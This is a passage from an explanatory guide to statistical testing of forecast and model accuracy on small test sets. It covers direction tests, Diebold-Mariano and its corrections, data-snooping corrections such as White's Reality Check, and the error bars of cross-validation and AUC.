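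Both figures are too optimistic. Fisher's exact test keeps the 13 up days and the 16 "up" forecasts fixed and calculates how often a random arrangement would match at least as well. The forecaster predicted "down" only four times. Four randomly chosen days would include at least three of the seven down days 10% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.10. The Pesaran-Timmermann test assumes its statistic follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only four "down" forecasts. For "always up", the statistic is undefined because the excess accuracy and the standard error are both zero.

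A forecaster can pass this test and still be less accurate than "always up". Suppose 65 of 100 days rise, and a forecaster calls 50 days "up" and gets 63 right. The expected accuracy would be 50% if the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, and the statistic is 2.7, which is strong evidence that the forecasts contain information. But "always up" gets 65 days right, so anyone deciding whether to use the forecasts also needs to compare them with that baseline.

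The test also does not correct for dependence between days. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, report that the Pesaran-Timmermann test, Fisher's test and the chi-squared test all indicate skill far too often when the observations are serially correlated. They recommend methods that allow for the correlation, including a bootstrap.

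### Comparing losses instead of hits

When models forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's price, the size of each error matters. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, introduced a paired comparison of such forecasts. It works with any measure of loss, such as squared or absolute error, and allows errors to be correlated over time and between models.

The test subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each day. It then divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the covariances between nearby days:

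DM = average difference / √( V / n ), with V = c₀ + 2 × (c₁ + … + c₍ₕ₋₁₎).

Here c₀ is the variance of the daily loss differences, c₁ is the covariance between differences one day apart, and so on. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of the best possible h-day forecast are correlated only when their targets overlap. It includes four covariances for a five-day horizon and none for a one-day horizon. In the original version, the result is significant at the 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

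In short tests, V tends to be too small, because the covariances measure distances from the sample's own average, which follows the data. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiply the statistic by

√( (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n ).

The correction also replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. For 30 forecasts with a five-day horizon, the factor is √(21.67/30), or 0.85, and the 5% limit rises from 1.96 to 2.05. A statistic of 2.30 shrinks to 1.95, and its p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.06. For a one-day horizon, the factor is 0.98, so the correction has little effect.

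When the test is applied to direction forecasts, with a loss of 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one, it compares the same wins and losses as McNemar's test. But it relies on an approximation that fails when the models rarely disagree. With five wins, no losses and 25 ties, the corrected test gives a p-value of 0.02, whereas McNemar's exact test gives 0.063 and the mid-p version gives 0.031. McNemar's test is therefore safer for one-day direction forecasts.

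### False alarms in short tests

In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated 10,000 comparisons between two equally accurate forecasters for each of many combinations of test size and horizon. They found that V often comes out negative when the horizon is long and the test short, because the estimated covariances are unreliable. The test statistic requires the square root of V, so it can't be computed when V is negative. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative V as zero, but this makes the statistic infinite, so any difference between the models counts as significant.

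The method in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) avoids negative estimates of V by using only the slowest waves in the series of loss differences. For 30 forecasts, these are the waves that complete one, two and three cycles during the test. Because three waves provide little information about V, the method raises the 5% limit from 1.96 to 2.45.

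The table shows how often each method, at a nominal level of 10%, found a difference where none existed. The results for the five-day horizon come from the simulations with moderately correlated errors.

| Forecasts | Horizon | V negative | 1997 correction, negative V counted as no difference | 1997 correction, negative V counted as a difference | Slow waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | never | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
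| 32 | 1 | never | 10.2% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| 16 | 5 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| 32 | 5 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 18.7% | 10.3% |
| 64 | 5 | 0.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 9.9% |

The 1997 correction works well for one-step forecasts, even with only 16 of them. With 32 five-step forecasts, it gives about one and a half times as many false alarms as it should, while the slow-wave method's false alarm rate stays close to 10%. Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected test for one-step forecasts, where it detects more real differences, and the slow-wave method for longer horizons.

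Neither method makes a short test very sensitive. With 32 one-step forecasts, the corrected test detected a difference in only 68% of simulations, even though one model's average squared error was three times the other's. The two models' errors were independent of each other in these simulations. Similar models tend to make similar errors, which partly cancel in the comparison and make a difference easier to detect.

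The good results for one-step forecasts also depend on loss differences being uncorrelated from one day to the next. Large market moves tend to cluster, so squared errors can be correlated even when hits and misses are not. In Coroneo and Iacone's simulations of one-step forecasts, when the correlation between successive shocks was 0.8, the test without covariances had a false alarm rate of 13% instead of 5% on 120 forecasts, and the rate was even higher on 40. The slow-wave method stayed close to 5% in both cases.

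Their example from real forecasts shows how large the effect can be. They compared professional economists' estimates of the current quarter's US unemployment rate with the naïve forecast of no change over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The standard statistic was 2.83, which seemed to be clear evidence that the economists were better. But successive loss differences had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because the naïve forecast kept missing in the same direction. A version of the test that includes the covariances gave 1.81, which is not significant even at the 10% level. Its variance estimate was about 2.4 times as large, equivalent to having only 16 independent quarters instead of 40.

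The argument that one-step errors are nearly uncorrelated applies to good forecasts, and a naïve baseline may not produce them. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that as the correlation grows, the Diebold-Mariano test first loses its ability to detect that a model beats a less accurate benchmark. Beyond a certain point, it also starts to indicate differences between equally good forecasts.

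### Resampling whole days or blocks

Clustered standard errors account for dependence without requiring an estimate of ρ. For 20 stocks over 15 days, the researcher counts each day's correct forecasts and subtracts the number expected at the overall accuracy. To get the standard error, the researcher squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of forecasts. At 55% accuracy, the expected number is 11 a day. The daily count would typically differ from 11 by 2.2 if the forecasts were independent, but by 5.8 at ρ = 0.3, and these larger differences widen the confidence interval.

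However, the 300 forecasts provide only 15 such differences. These are slightly too small because they are measured from the test's own average, and an estimate based on so few values is itself unreliable. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 clustered standard errors covers the true value about 92% of the time with 15 days. With six clusters, such as 30 days divided into five-day blocks, coverage falls to 87%. Using the t distribution and dividing by the number of clusters minus one corrects the coverage in the simplest case, with equal and independent clusters, but widens the interval. Bowyer and colleagues found similar undercoverage in simulations of exams with clustered questions.

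The block bootstrap applies the same idea to resampling. It draws blocks of consecutive days, rather than single days, and joins them until the new sample is as long as the original. This preserves the dependence within each block but loses it across the joins, so blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts. However, a 30-day test contains only six separate five-day blocks or three ten-day blocks. Unless the user selects blocks, Gogas's application draws test rows one at a time, which makes its bootstrap intervals too narrow for overlapping targets.

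Studies disagree about how well such resampling works. In Coroneo and Iacone's simulations with 40 forecasts, a block bootstrap gave about the right number of false alarms. They used it to set the cutoff for a statistic whose standard error already included covariances, and the dependence in these simulations faded within a few periods. Qiu used a simpler version, resampling whole templates or software projects and taking the spread of the resulting scores as the interval.

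| Test set | Sources | Cases per source | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 50 | 2 | 97% |
| Maths problems | 20 | 5 | 93% |
| Maths problems | 10 | 10 | 85% |
| Programming tasks | 8 | 5 | 91% |
| Programming tasks | 4 | 10 | 82% |
| Programming tasks | 2 | 20 | 53% |
| Programming tasks | 1 | 40 | 0% |

If all 40 tasks come from one project, resampling whole projects produces the same 40 tasks every time, so the interval has zero width. Likewise, blocks drawn from a single calm period contain no information about turbulent periods.

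Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, this raised coverage for the concentrated test sets to between 93% and 98%. On the programming tasks, the correction worked even with a single project, and the results of three earlier systems were almost as useful for planning as those of ten. A researcher testing a forecaster could likewise estimate ρ from the validation period or from older models' forecasts over several years.

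That estimate would be less reliable than Qiu's. The study used tasks with no order in time, so it did not test whether a correlation measured in one period holds in the next. Even on the same programming tasks, most systems had a ρ between about 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks per project, the design effect then ranges from 1.1 to 2.4, so a value taken from other systems can be far from the correct one for a particular system.

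## What happens when the best of many models is picked on one small test

Suppose a researcher tests ten forecasters with no skill on the same 30 days, and their results are independent of each other. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of the ten will score about 64% on average. On 250 days, the best will still score about 55%.

A measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus a chance error. For a model that the researcher chose before the test, positive and negative errors balance out on average. The model with the highest score usually got there with the help of a positive error. If all the models are equally good, the expected top score is about

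true accuracy + c × standard error,

where c is the average of the highest of that many random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws c is 1.54, and the standard error is 9.1 points on 30 days and 3.2 points on 250.

| Models without skill | Expected best accuracy, 30 days | Expected best accuracy, 250 days | Chance that at least one gets 20 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
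| 2 | 55% | 52% | 10% |
| 5 | 61% | 54% | 22% |
| 10 | 64% | 55% | 40% |
| 50 | 70% | 57% | 92% |
| 100 | 73% | 58% | 99% |

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares this kind of selection to a stock-market fraud. A sender tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who received the correct forecast. If the list starts with 1,024 people, 32 of them will have received only correct forecasts after five weeks, although the sender knows nothing about the market.

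The top score also overstates the winner's accuracy when the models differ in skill. Suppose the true accuracies of ten independent forecasters follow a bell curve around 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a 30-day test, the winner scores about 70% on average, but its true accuracy averages only about 56%, barely above the 55% expected of a model picked at random. On a 250-day test, the winner's score averages 62% and its true accuracy 58%.

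### Similar models share their luck

Forecasters' scores are rarely independent, because the models are often trained on the same data and always tested on the same days. If every pair of models has the same correlation r between their scores, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). This is because all the models share part of the chance error in their scores. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance and can't affect the ranking, so only each model's own part can put it ahead of the others by chance.

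If ten models without skill are tested on 30 days, the expected accuracy of the best one is 64% when their results are independent, 60% when the correlation between them is 0.5, and 56% when it is 0.8. At 0.8, picking the best of ten inflates accuracy about as much as picking the best of two or three independent models. But correlated models also share luck, so a favourable month can lift all ten well above 50%, and comparing them with each other would not reveal this.

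*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) shows both kinds of luck on data with no signal. The data were brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces or places. Varoquaux swapped the two labels in every second recording session, so no program should be able to tell them apart better than chance. He then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines, combining two common classifiers with different amounts of smoothing and numbers of selected brain locations.

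On all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. On subsets of six sessions the scores went up to 57%, and on subsets of four sessions up to 71%. A researcher who had only those four sessions, tried every pipeline and reported the best one would have announced an accuracy of 71% for nothing. The average score of all the pipelines also moved from one subset to another, which is the shared part of the luck. Varoquaux suggests that the person's attention may have drifted, or that successive scans were so similar that they carried less information than their number implies. (The scores come from cross-validation, whose error bars are a subject for the next section.)

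He also examined a machine-learning contest on Kaggle to recognise schizophrenia from brain scans. Each method was scored on a public test set of 30 people and a private one of 28, and its two scores differed by roughly 15 percentage points. Sampling error alone could produce a gap this large. If a method has a true accuracy of 75%, the difference between its accuracies on two such groups has a standard error of 11 points, and exceeds 15 points about one time in five.

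The public and private scores both contain errors, so the error in either one is smaller than the difference between them. Varoquaux estimates it as half the difference, but the squares of independent errors add, so for errors of similar size, dividing by √2 is more accurate and gives about 11 points. An entrant who used the public scores to choose between two methods a few points apart would have learned little about which would score better on the private set.

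### Correcting for the search

The cleanest remedy is to choose the winner on validation data and use the test set once, for that model alone, so that selection doesn't bias its test score. Researchers who have already compared many models on the test set can still correct the result for the number of models they tried.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each model's p-value by the number of models. A single forecaster needs 20 correct days out of 30 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05 against random guessing with a fair coin. The best of ten needs 23, because the correction raises the p-value for 22 correct days from 0.008 to 0.08. For the seven mood inputs of the Twitter study, it raises the p-value for 13 correct days from 0.0037 to 0.026. The correction also makes real skill harder to detect. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 65% gets at least 20 days right in 51% of 30-day tests,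 but at least 23 in only 12%.

Bonferroni's correction is valid however the models are related, but it is too strict when they are similar. Ten copies of one network count as ten models, although they all get the same score and so have only one chance of a lucky result.

White's Reality Check takes the similarity into account. It compares all the models with a benchmark, such as the naïve forecast, and estimates how large the best lead would be if no model were better than the benchmark. The researcher takes four steps:

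1. Compute each model's average lead over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Draw a new sample of test days in blocks, with repeats allowed, and use the same days for every model.
3. Compute each model's average lead on the new sample, subtract its original lead, and note the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the largest original lead. Subtracting the original leads makes every model exactly as good as the benchmark on average, and using the same days for every model preserves the correlations between models.

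White tried the Reality Check on 3,654 simple models of the S&P 500 share index, each using a different set of three indicators out of 29. Over 758 trading days, the best model forecast the direction correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a benchmark based only on the average past return. The p-value was 0.0036 when the best model was tested as if it were the only one tried, but 0.204 with the Reality Check. Even with three years of data, a lead of about 4 percentage points was weak evidence after such a large search. Bonferroni's correction would have given a p-value of 1. The Reality Check was less severe because it accounts for correlation between forecasts, and many of these were highly correlated. For long stretches, the p-value barely rose as White added more models.

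The Reality Check treats every model as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding poor models to the comparison can raise the p-value and hide a good one. Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, or SPA test, divides each lead by its standard error and keeps clearly inferior models from affecting the result. Hansen, Kim and Lunde (2003), in *Testing for Superior Predictive Ability using Ox*, explain how to read the output. The main p-value comes with a lower and an upper bound, based on more lenient and stricter assumptions about the poor models, respectively. The program also prints how large a lead, in standard errors, a model would have needed for significance. If that figure is large, the data contain little information, and a high p-value is only weak evidence for the benchmark.

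*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a procedure that compares models without a benchmark and can keep more than one. It first tests whether all the models are equally good. If the test finds a difference, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest again, until it no longer finds one. Given enough data, the remaining set contains the best model with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%. On a short test, the set may still contain every model.

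| Method | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | One p-value per model | A corrected p-value per model |
| Reality Check | Each day's losses for all models and a benchmark | One p-value for the best model's lead |
| SPA test | Outcomes, all forecasts including the benchmark's, a measure of loss | One p-value with a lower and an upper bound |
| Model Confidence Set | Each day's losses for all models, a confidence level | A set of models and a p-value for each model |

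These methods correct only for the models the researcher enters. Someone who tries 50 versions and enters the best ten gets a p-value that is too low. The methods also don't correct for searching in an earlier step, such as the choice of inputs. Gogas generated 80 cases with 120 predictors of pure noise. Choosing the predictors once on all the training data gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77. Choosing them again inside each split, without the cases used for scoring, gave 0.42.

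### Leads over the naïve forecast on 59 series

Gogas's application, 4Cast Lab, trains ten models, including a neural network, and compares them with a naïve benchmark. To measure how often a model would appear to beat the benchmark by chance, Gogas simulated 200 random walks, each with a 60-month test set. Each step in a random walk is independent of the past, so no model can really beat the last known value. Yet the best of the ten models had a lower error than the benchmark in 32% of the series. When the application chose one model using the training data, that model beat the benchmark in 25% of the series in one half of the simulation and 21% in the other. Requiring a significant Diebold-Mariano test reduced these figures to 0% and 1%.

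Two things keep the false success rate for ten models down to 32%. A model fitted to a random walk learns only noise, and usually does worse than the naïve forecast. The ten models are also far from independent. If each had an independent 23% chance of beating the benchmark, at least one would do so in 93% of the series.

The protection makes real signals harder to detect. On simulated series with a strong signal, the chosen model had a significant lead only 36% of the time. The SPA test detected the signal in 43% of these series, and the Reality Check detected it in none.

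Gogas then ran the application on 59 monthly series drawn at random from M4, a large forecasting competition. The median test set had 62 months. The table gives the percentage of series with each result. The Holm correction is a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni's.

| Result | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test set beats the benchmark | 78% | 83% | 85% | 68% |
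| Model chosen on training data beats the benchmark | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| Its lead is significant | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| Its lead is significant after the Holm correction | 39% | 37% | 27% | 5% |
| SPA test finds a model better than the benchmark | 47% | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| Reality Check finds a model better than the benchmark | 20% | 17% | 14% | 3% |

About a third of the chosen models' leads were not significant at horizons of up to six months, rising to about three quarters at twelve months. Some of these models may well have had skill that a 62-month test was too short to confirm.

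The gap between the first two rows grows from 9 points at one month to 32 at twelve, and luck on the test set probably explains only part of it. At twelve months the chosen model was significantly worse than the benchmark in 17% of the series, so choosing on the training data sometimes led to a bad model. Gogas found that trending series caused much of the problem. Defining the target as a change instead of a level raised the share of series with a lead over the benchmark at one month to 86%, though the lead was significant in only 51% of all series.

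Forecasts of US unemployment twelve months ahead show how the way a model is selected can reverse a conclusion. On a test of 182 months, gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, had an error 19% below that of the naïve forecast. Anyone who compared the ten models on the test set would probably have reported a success. But the model chosen on the training data was linear regression, and its error was 16% above that of the naïve forecast. The SPA test gave a p-value of 0.12, and the 90% Model Confidence Set kept all ten models. Gogas treats the advantage of the tree-based methods as a hypothesis to test on new data, which seems right.

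Software bugs can also make a correction fail. The simulation revealed one in 4Cast Lab's own SPA test, which returned a p-value near 0, instead of 1, whenever no model beat the benchmark. As a result, the test reported skill in 22% of one set of random walks and 32% of the other. Earlier checks against reference software missed the bug because they covered only cases in which at least one model beat the benchmark.

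### Claims of outperformance in medical imaging

Readers usually can't apply these corrections to published results, because papers rarely list which cases each model got right. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate the role of chance without that information. It covers 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed the new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the papers on classification (assigning an image to a category) and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour) used a significance test.

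For each paper with the necessary figures, they calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the first. In classification, the calculation starts from a prior that favours neither method and updates it using the cases that only one of them got right. If, in a 30-day test, one forecaster were right on five days when its rival was wrong, and wrong on three days when its rival was right, the calculation would give a 25% chance that it was no better than its rival.

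To estimate the number of discordant images, Christodoulou and colleagues needed the share of images that both methods got right. They measured this share for five networks on 12 other imaging tasks and used the median, 0.67. Suppose two methods have accuracies of 80% and 79% on 500 images. With that share, only the first method is right on 65 images, only the second is right on 60, and the probability of a false claim is about 33%. The one-point lead and the 500 images are both medians for the classification papers.

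The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers and 53% of the 131 segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that confirming a one-point lead in classification takes a test set at least eight times the usual size, or 4,000 images. In the example above it would take about 6,800.

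These percentages count the papers in which chance is a serious alternative explanation, so they do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The assumed overlap also makes the classification result look worse than it probably is. If both methods have an accuracy above about 84%, they must agree on more than 67% of the images. The study then uses the lowest overlap that is arithmetically possible, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image, although real methods often fail on the same difficult ones. Christodoulou and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with an overlap of 0.83, which removes the problem for accuracies up to about 91%.

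Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The calculation compares only the top two methods in each paper, as if nobody had searched for them. It leaves out the versions that researchers tried and discarded on the same test images, a practice that Christodoulou and colleagues mention as a major cause of false claims. The study also excludes papers that relied on cross-validation alone, and its classification results are for accuracy, not AUC. The 86% comes from only 43 classification papers at one conference, so it is uncertain by about 10 points, but a correction of that size would not change the conclusion that most of these leads could easily be luck.

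### Results that never appear in print

Selection continues after the test, when researchers decide what to submit and journals decide what to accept. Suppose many teams each test one forecaster with no skill, and only results with a one-sided p-value below 0.05 are published. On 30-day tests, 5% of the teams get a publishable result, and their published accuracies average 69%. On 250-day tests, about 4% do, with an average of 57%. If each team instead picks the best of ten independent models and doesn't correct for having tried ten, 40% of the 30-day tests produce a publishable result.

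In a literature of this kind, published accuracy falls as tests grow, even though no forecaster has any skill. Varoquaux found such a decline in brain imaging. Across studies from several reviews, small studies generally reported higher accuracy than large ones. Depression was an exception, but none of the depression studies in that comparison was large.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that large studies often combine patients from several hospitals and scanners, which may make the task harder. Varoquaux notes that very few studies have compared large mixed groups with small uniform ones using the same methods. In one that did, on autism, pooling data from many sites improved the predictions. This is evidence against the explanation, but it comes from only one study.

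Varoquaux recommends registering the analysis before seeing the results and testing new methods on several data sets. He admits that he has not always worked this way and that some of his own promising results did not hold up on other data.

No correction can account for attempts that nobody reports. White's procedure lets researchers continue each other's searches without revealing their models. They only need to share the data, the benchmark, the resampling settings, the best lead so far and the largest lead from each resample. But the p-value would be right only if the teams whose models failed also took part, and those teams have the least reason to.

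## What repeated splits add, and what they cannot

When a test is short, researchers often repeat it by training the same network several times, dividing the data in several ways, or moving the forecast date forward. The spread of the resulting scores reflects only what changed between repetitions, even though it looks like an error bar.

| Repetition | What changes | What the spread of scores leaves out |
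|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same test set | Random choices in training | Chance in which days the test contains |
| New random splits | Training cases and test cases | Cases outside the data set, and the order in time |
| Rolling origins | The forecast date and the data before it | Periods outside the data set |

### Five seeds on the same thirty days

Training a network starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so changing it produces a slightly different network from the same data.

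Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 55% with any seed, and for any two seeds, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of days. A researcher trains it with five seeds and scores all five networks on the same 30 days. The scores have a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points, so the standard error of their average would appear to be 5.0/√5, or 2.2 points. The true standard error is 7.9 points, because an unusually hard or easy month affects all five networks. It is 9.1 points with one seed, and an unlimited number of seeds would only reduce it to 7.6.

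Running several seeds is still worthwhile. If one design beats another by 2 points and each design's score varies by 5 points from seed to seed, a lucky seed could easily explain the lead. But a design that wins with every seed may still be ahead because of those 30 test days.

### Why fifty splits are not fifty tests

New random splits change the test cases as well. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the cases into k groups, called folds, and for each fold trains a model on the other folds and tests it on that one. In repeated random splitting, the researcher repeatedly sets aside a random part of the cases for testing, such as 20%, and trains on the rest. Every case eventually serves as a test case, so these methods use a small data set much more fully than a single split does.

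But the scores from different splits are not independent. With 100 cases and random test sets of 20, two test sets share four cases on average, and two training sets of 80 share 64. If the 100 cases happen to be easy, every split draws on those same easy cases.

Suppose a researcher compares two models on J splits and records the difference between their scores each time. If each difference has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average difference is

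σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/J ).

The observed variance of the differences, S², estimates only σ² × (1 − ρ), because an error shared by all the splits does not make the differences vary. Dividing the first expression by the second gives a variance for the average of (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × S². The usual formula, S²/J, omits the second term.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, point out that most significance tests in machine learning ignore the variability that comes from the choice of training set. Their widely used correction is

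variance of the average = ( 1/J + n_test/n_train ) × S²,

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training cases. The formula above gives this result if ρ equals the share of cases in the test set. This is also the correlation that shared test cases alone would produce if training always led to the same model. For splits of unequal size, the Python function in digimatchem's *corrected_resampled_ttest* uses the average ratio.

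With 50 splits that each hold out 20% of the data for testing, the usual formula multiplies S² by 0.02 and the corrected one by 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27. This makes the corrected standard error √13.5, or about 3.7, times as large. If one model leads by 3 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, the usual standard error is 0.85 and the lead looks highly significant. The corrected standard error is 3.1, which is larger than the lead. Increasing the number of splits to 1,000 would reduce the usual standard error to 0.19, but the corrected one only to 3.0.

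In simulations, *Inference for the Generalization Error* found that tests based on such corrections tended not to give too many false alarms, unlike other tests available at the time, and still had good power. But the correction depends on an assumed value of ρ, which can't be estimated from the scores. Their scatter determines only σ² × (1 − ρ), so many combinations of σ² and ρ fit the same scatter, and each implies a different variance for the average. More generally, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula estimates the variance of a k-fold score without bias for every possible distribution of the data.

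### The real error of cross-validated accuracy

Varoquaux measured the error directly with simulated data, where the true accuracy is available. He drew cases from two overlapping groups, set so that a linear classifier would be right about 75% of the time. He cross-validated the classifier on 30 to 1,000 cases, then scored it on 10,000 new ones, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The table shows his results for 50 random splits with 20% of the cases in each test set. The error should exceed each margin 5% of the time in each direction. The third column is the naive margin multiplied by 3.7.

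| Cases | Naive margin | With the Nadeau-Bengio correction | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 points | ±12.5 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±7.3 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±1.1 | ±4.0 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 |

The correction is nearly exact for 300 or more cases but slightly too small for 30. It is probably too small because models trained on nearly the same few cases make similar mistakes, which the assumed correlation does not account for.

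The table also shows how much repeated splitting helps. With 100 cases, a single test on 20 of them would have a margin of about ±16 points, so the 50 splits halve the margin. A test on 100 new cases would have a margin of about ±7, and adding more splits cannot bring the margin much below that. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule for the simulated data, which needs no training, the errors were almost as large, so most of the error came from which cases were in the sample.

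With 100 cases, leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one case at a time, had an actual margin of error of ±10.3 points and a naive margin of ±7.4. Using 50 repeated splits gave a better estimate of accuracy, but the naive margin of ±2.0 understated the actual error by much more.

In an experiment on real brain scans, researchers cross-validated on one half of each data set and compared the result with the accuracy on the other half. The margins of error were at least ±10 points, partly because the second half was also a limited sample. Varoquaux's rule of thumb is ±15 points for 30 cases, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, with larger errors if the cases are correlated. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies he collected was 89.

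### AUC across small folds

Cross-validation creates an extra problem for AUC because the scores come from several models. One option is to pool the scores from all the folds and compute a single AUC.

Suppose a dataset has 15 up days and 15 down days, and a model with no useful signal outputs the share of up days in its training data. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, the model that scores an up day was trained on the other 14 up days and all 15 down days, so it outputs 14/29, or 0.48. The model that scores a down day outputs 15/29, or 0.52. Every up day ranks below every down day, so the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy is also 0%.

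Real models show a weaker form of this bias. In *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) obtained pooled AUCs below 0.3 from ten-fold cross-validation on random data. Giving every fold the same mix of classes reduces the bias, but a fold of three cases can't be half positive and half negative, and even this small imbalance caused substantial bias. The bias is greatest when the signal is weak, as it usually is in market forecasts.

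Parker and colleagues recommend computing an AUC in each fold and averaging the results. This removes the bias because each AUC then uses scores from only one model. But splitting 30 cases into ten folds leaves only three in each. A fold with both classes has only two pairs of cases from opposite classes, so without ties its AUC is 0, ½ or 1. If the folds are random and the classes balanced, on average 22% of the folds contain only one class and have no AUC.

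*Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) reanalyses a comparison of methods for predicting whether a chemical compound is active in a laboratory test, or assay. The original researchers used three-fold cross-validation on data covering about 456,000 compounds and more than 1,300 assays, and concluded that deep learning significantly outperformed all its competitors. Its lead over the support vector machine, an older method, had a p-value of about 0.0000002.

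One of the smaller assays had only 100 compounds, ten of them inactive.

| Fold | Active | Inactive | AUC, neural network | AUC, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 29 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 29 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The older method has an average AUC of about 0.67, against 0.57 for the network. But the second fold has only one inactive compound, so its AUC is the share of the 29 active compounds that score higher than that one, which is 28 of 29 for the older method and 18 of 29 for the network. Without that fold, the network is slightly ahead, by 0.54 to 0.53. In a much larger assay, the older method led in all three folds, with an average of 0.93 against 0.90. The original significance test gave the first assay more weight because it ranked the leads by size and ignored how uncertain they were.

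Robinson and colleagues instead counted how often each method won. The network had the higher average AUC in 50.1% to 56.4% of assays (95% Wilson interval). So despite the tiny p-value, choosing the network could be wrong almost half the time. Each of the two methods came first in 24.6% of all folds, and the other methods shared the rest. On test sets of more than 1,000 compounds, the older method beat the network 62.5% of the time.

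They also report a narrower interval of 50.2% to 53.4%, which counts every fold as an independent test. That interval is too narrow, because any two training sets in three-fold cross-validation share half their cases. Counting wins also ignores the size of each lead and can miss real differences. The reanalysis undermines the claim that deep learning is clearly superior, but it doesn't prove that the older method is better. The researchers note that experts might get better results from some of the networks.

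Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids the bias of pooling without relying on tiny folds. The researcher removes one positive and one negative case, trains on all the others, and checks whether the positive case gets the higher score. The researcher repeats this for every such pair, and the AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Both scores in a pair come from the same model, and every training set has the same mix of classes.

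In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) tested leave-pair-out on 10,000 simulated data sets of 30 cases for each setting. On data without a signal, its average AUC was close to the correct 0.5, while the average for leave-one-out was clearly too low when the cases had only ten features. On prostate scans, leave-pair-out was again almost unbiased. *Leave-one-out crossvalidation favors inaccurate estimators*, from the Section for Clinical Biometrics, also found in a simulation with 50 cases that leave-one-out underestimates AUC and that leave-pair-out was among the most accurate methods.

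Removing the bias does not remove the sampling error. In the simulations without a signal, Montoya Perez and colleagues found no notable difference in variance between leave-pair-out and leave-one-out when the classes were fairly balanced. The estimates from both methods varied more when only 10% of the cases were positive.

The method also requires many more training runs than leave-one-out. With 15 positives and 15 negatives, it needs 225 runs instead of 30. The tournament version, which also compares cases of the same class to produce an ROC curve, needs 435. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* mentions an efficient shortcut for models based on regularised least squares, but a neural network normally needs every run.

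### Moving the forecast date forward

All the methods so far mix past and future cases. Li's test on pure noise showed that a model can then seem to have skill only because its test days lie right beside training days. More random splits repeat this leak, so the scores may agree closely while all being too high.

Rolling-origin evaluation keeps the data in time order. The researcher trains the model on data up to a certain date, the origin, and scores the forecasts that follow. The researcher then repeatedly moves the origin forward and retrains the model with the newly available data. The training data can grow each time or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest days. When the forecast horizon is longer than one day, the researcher has to leave out training cases whose outcomes were still unknown at the origin.

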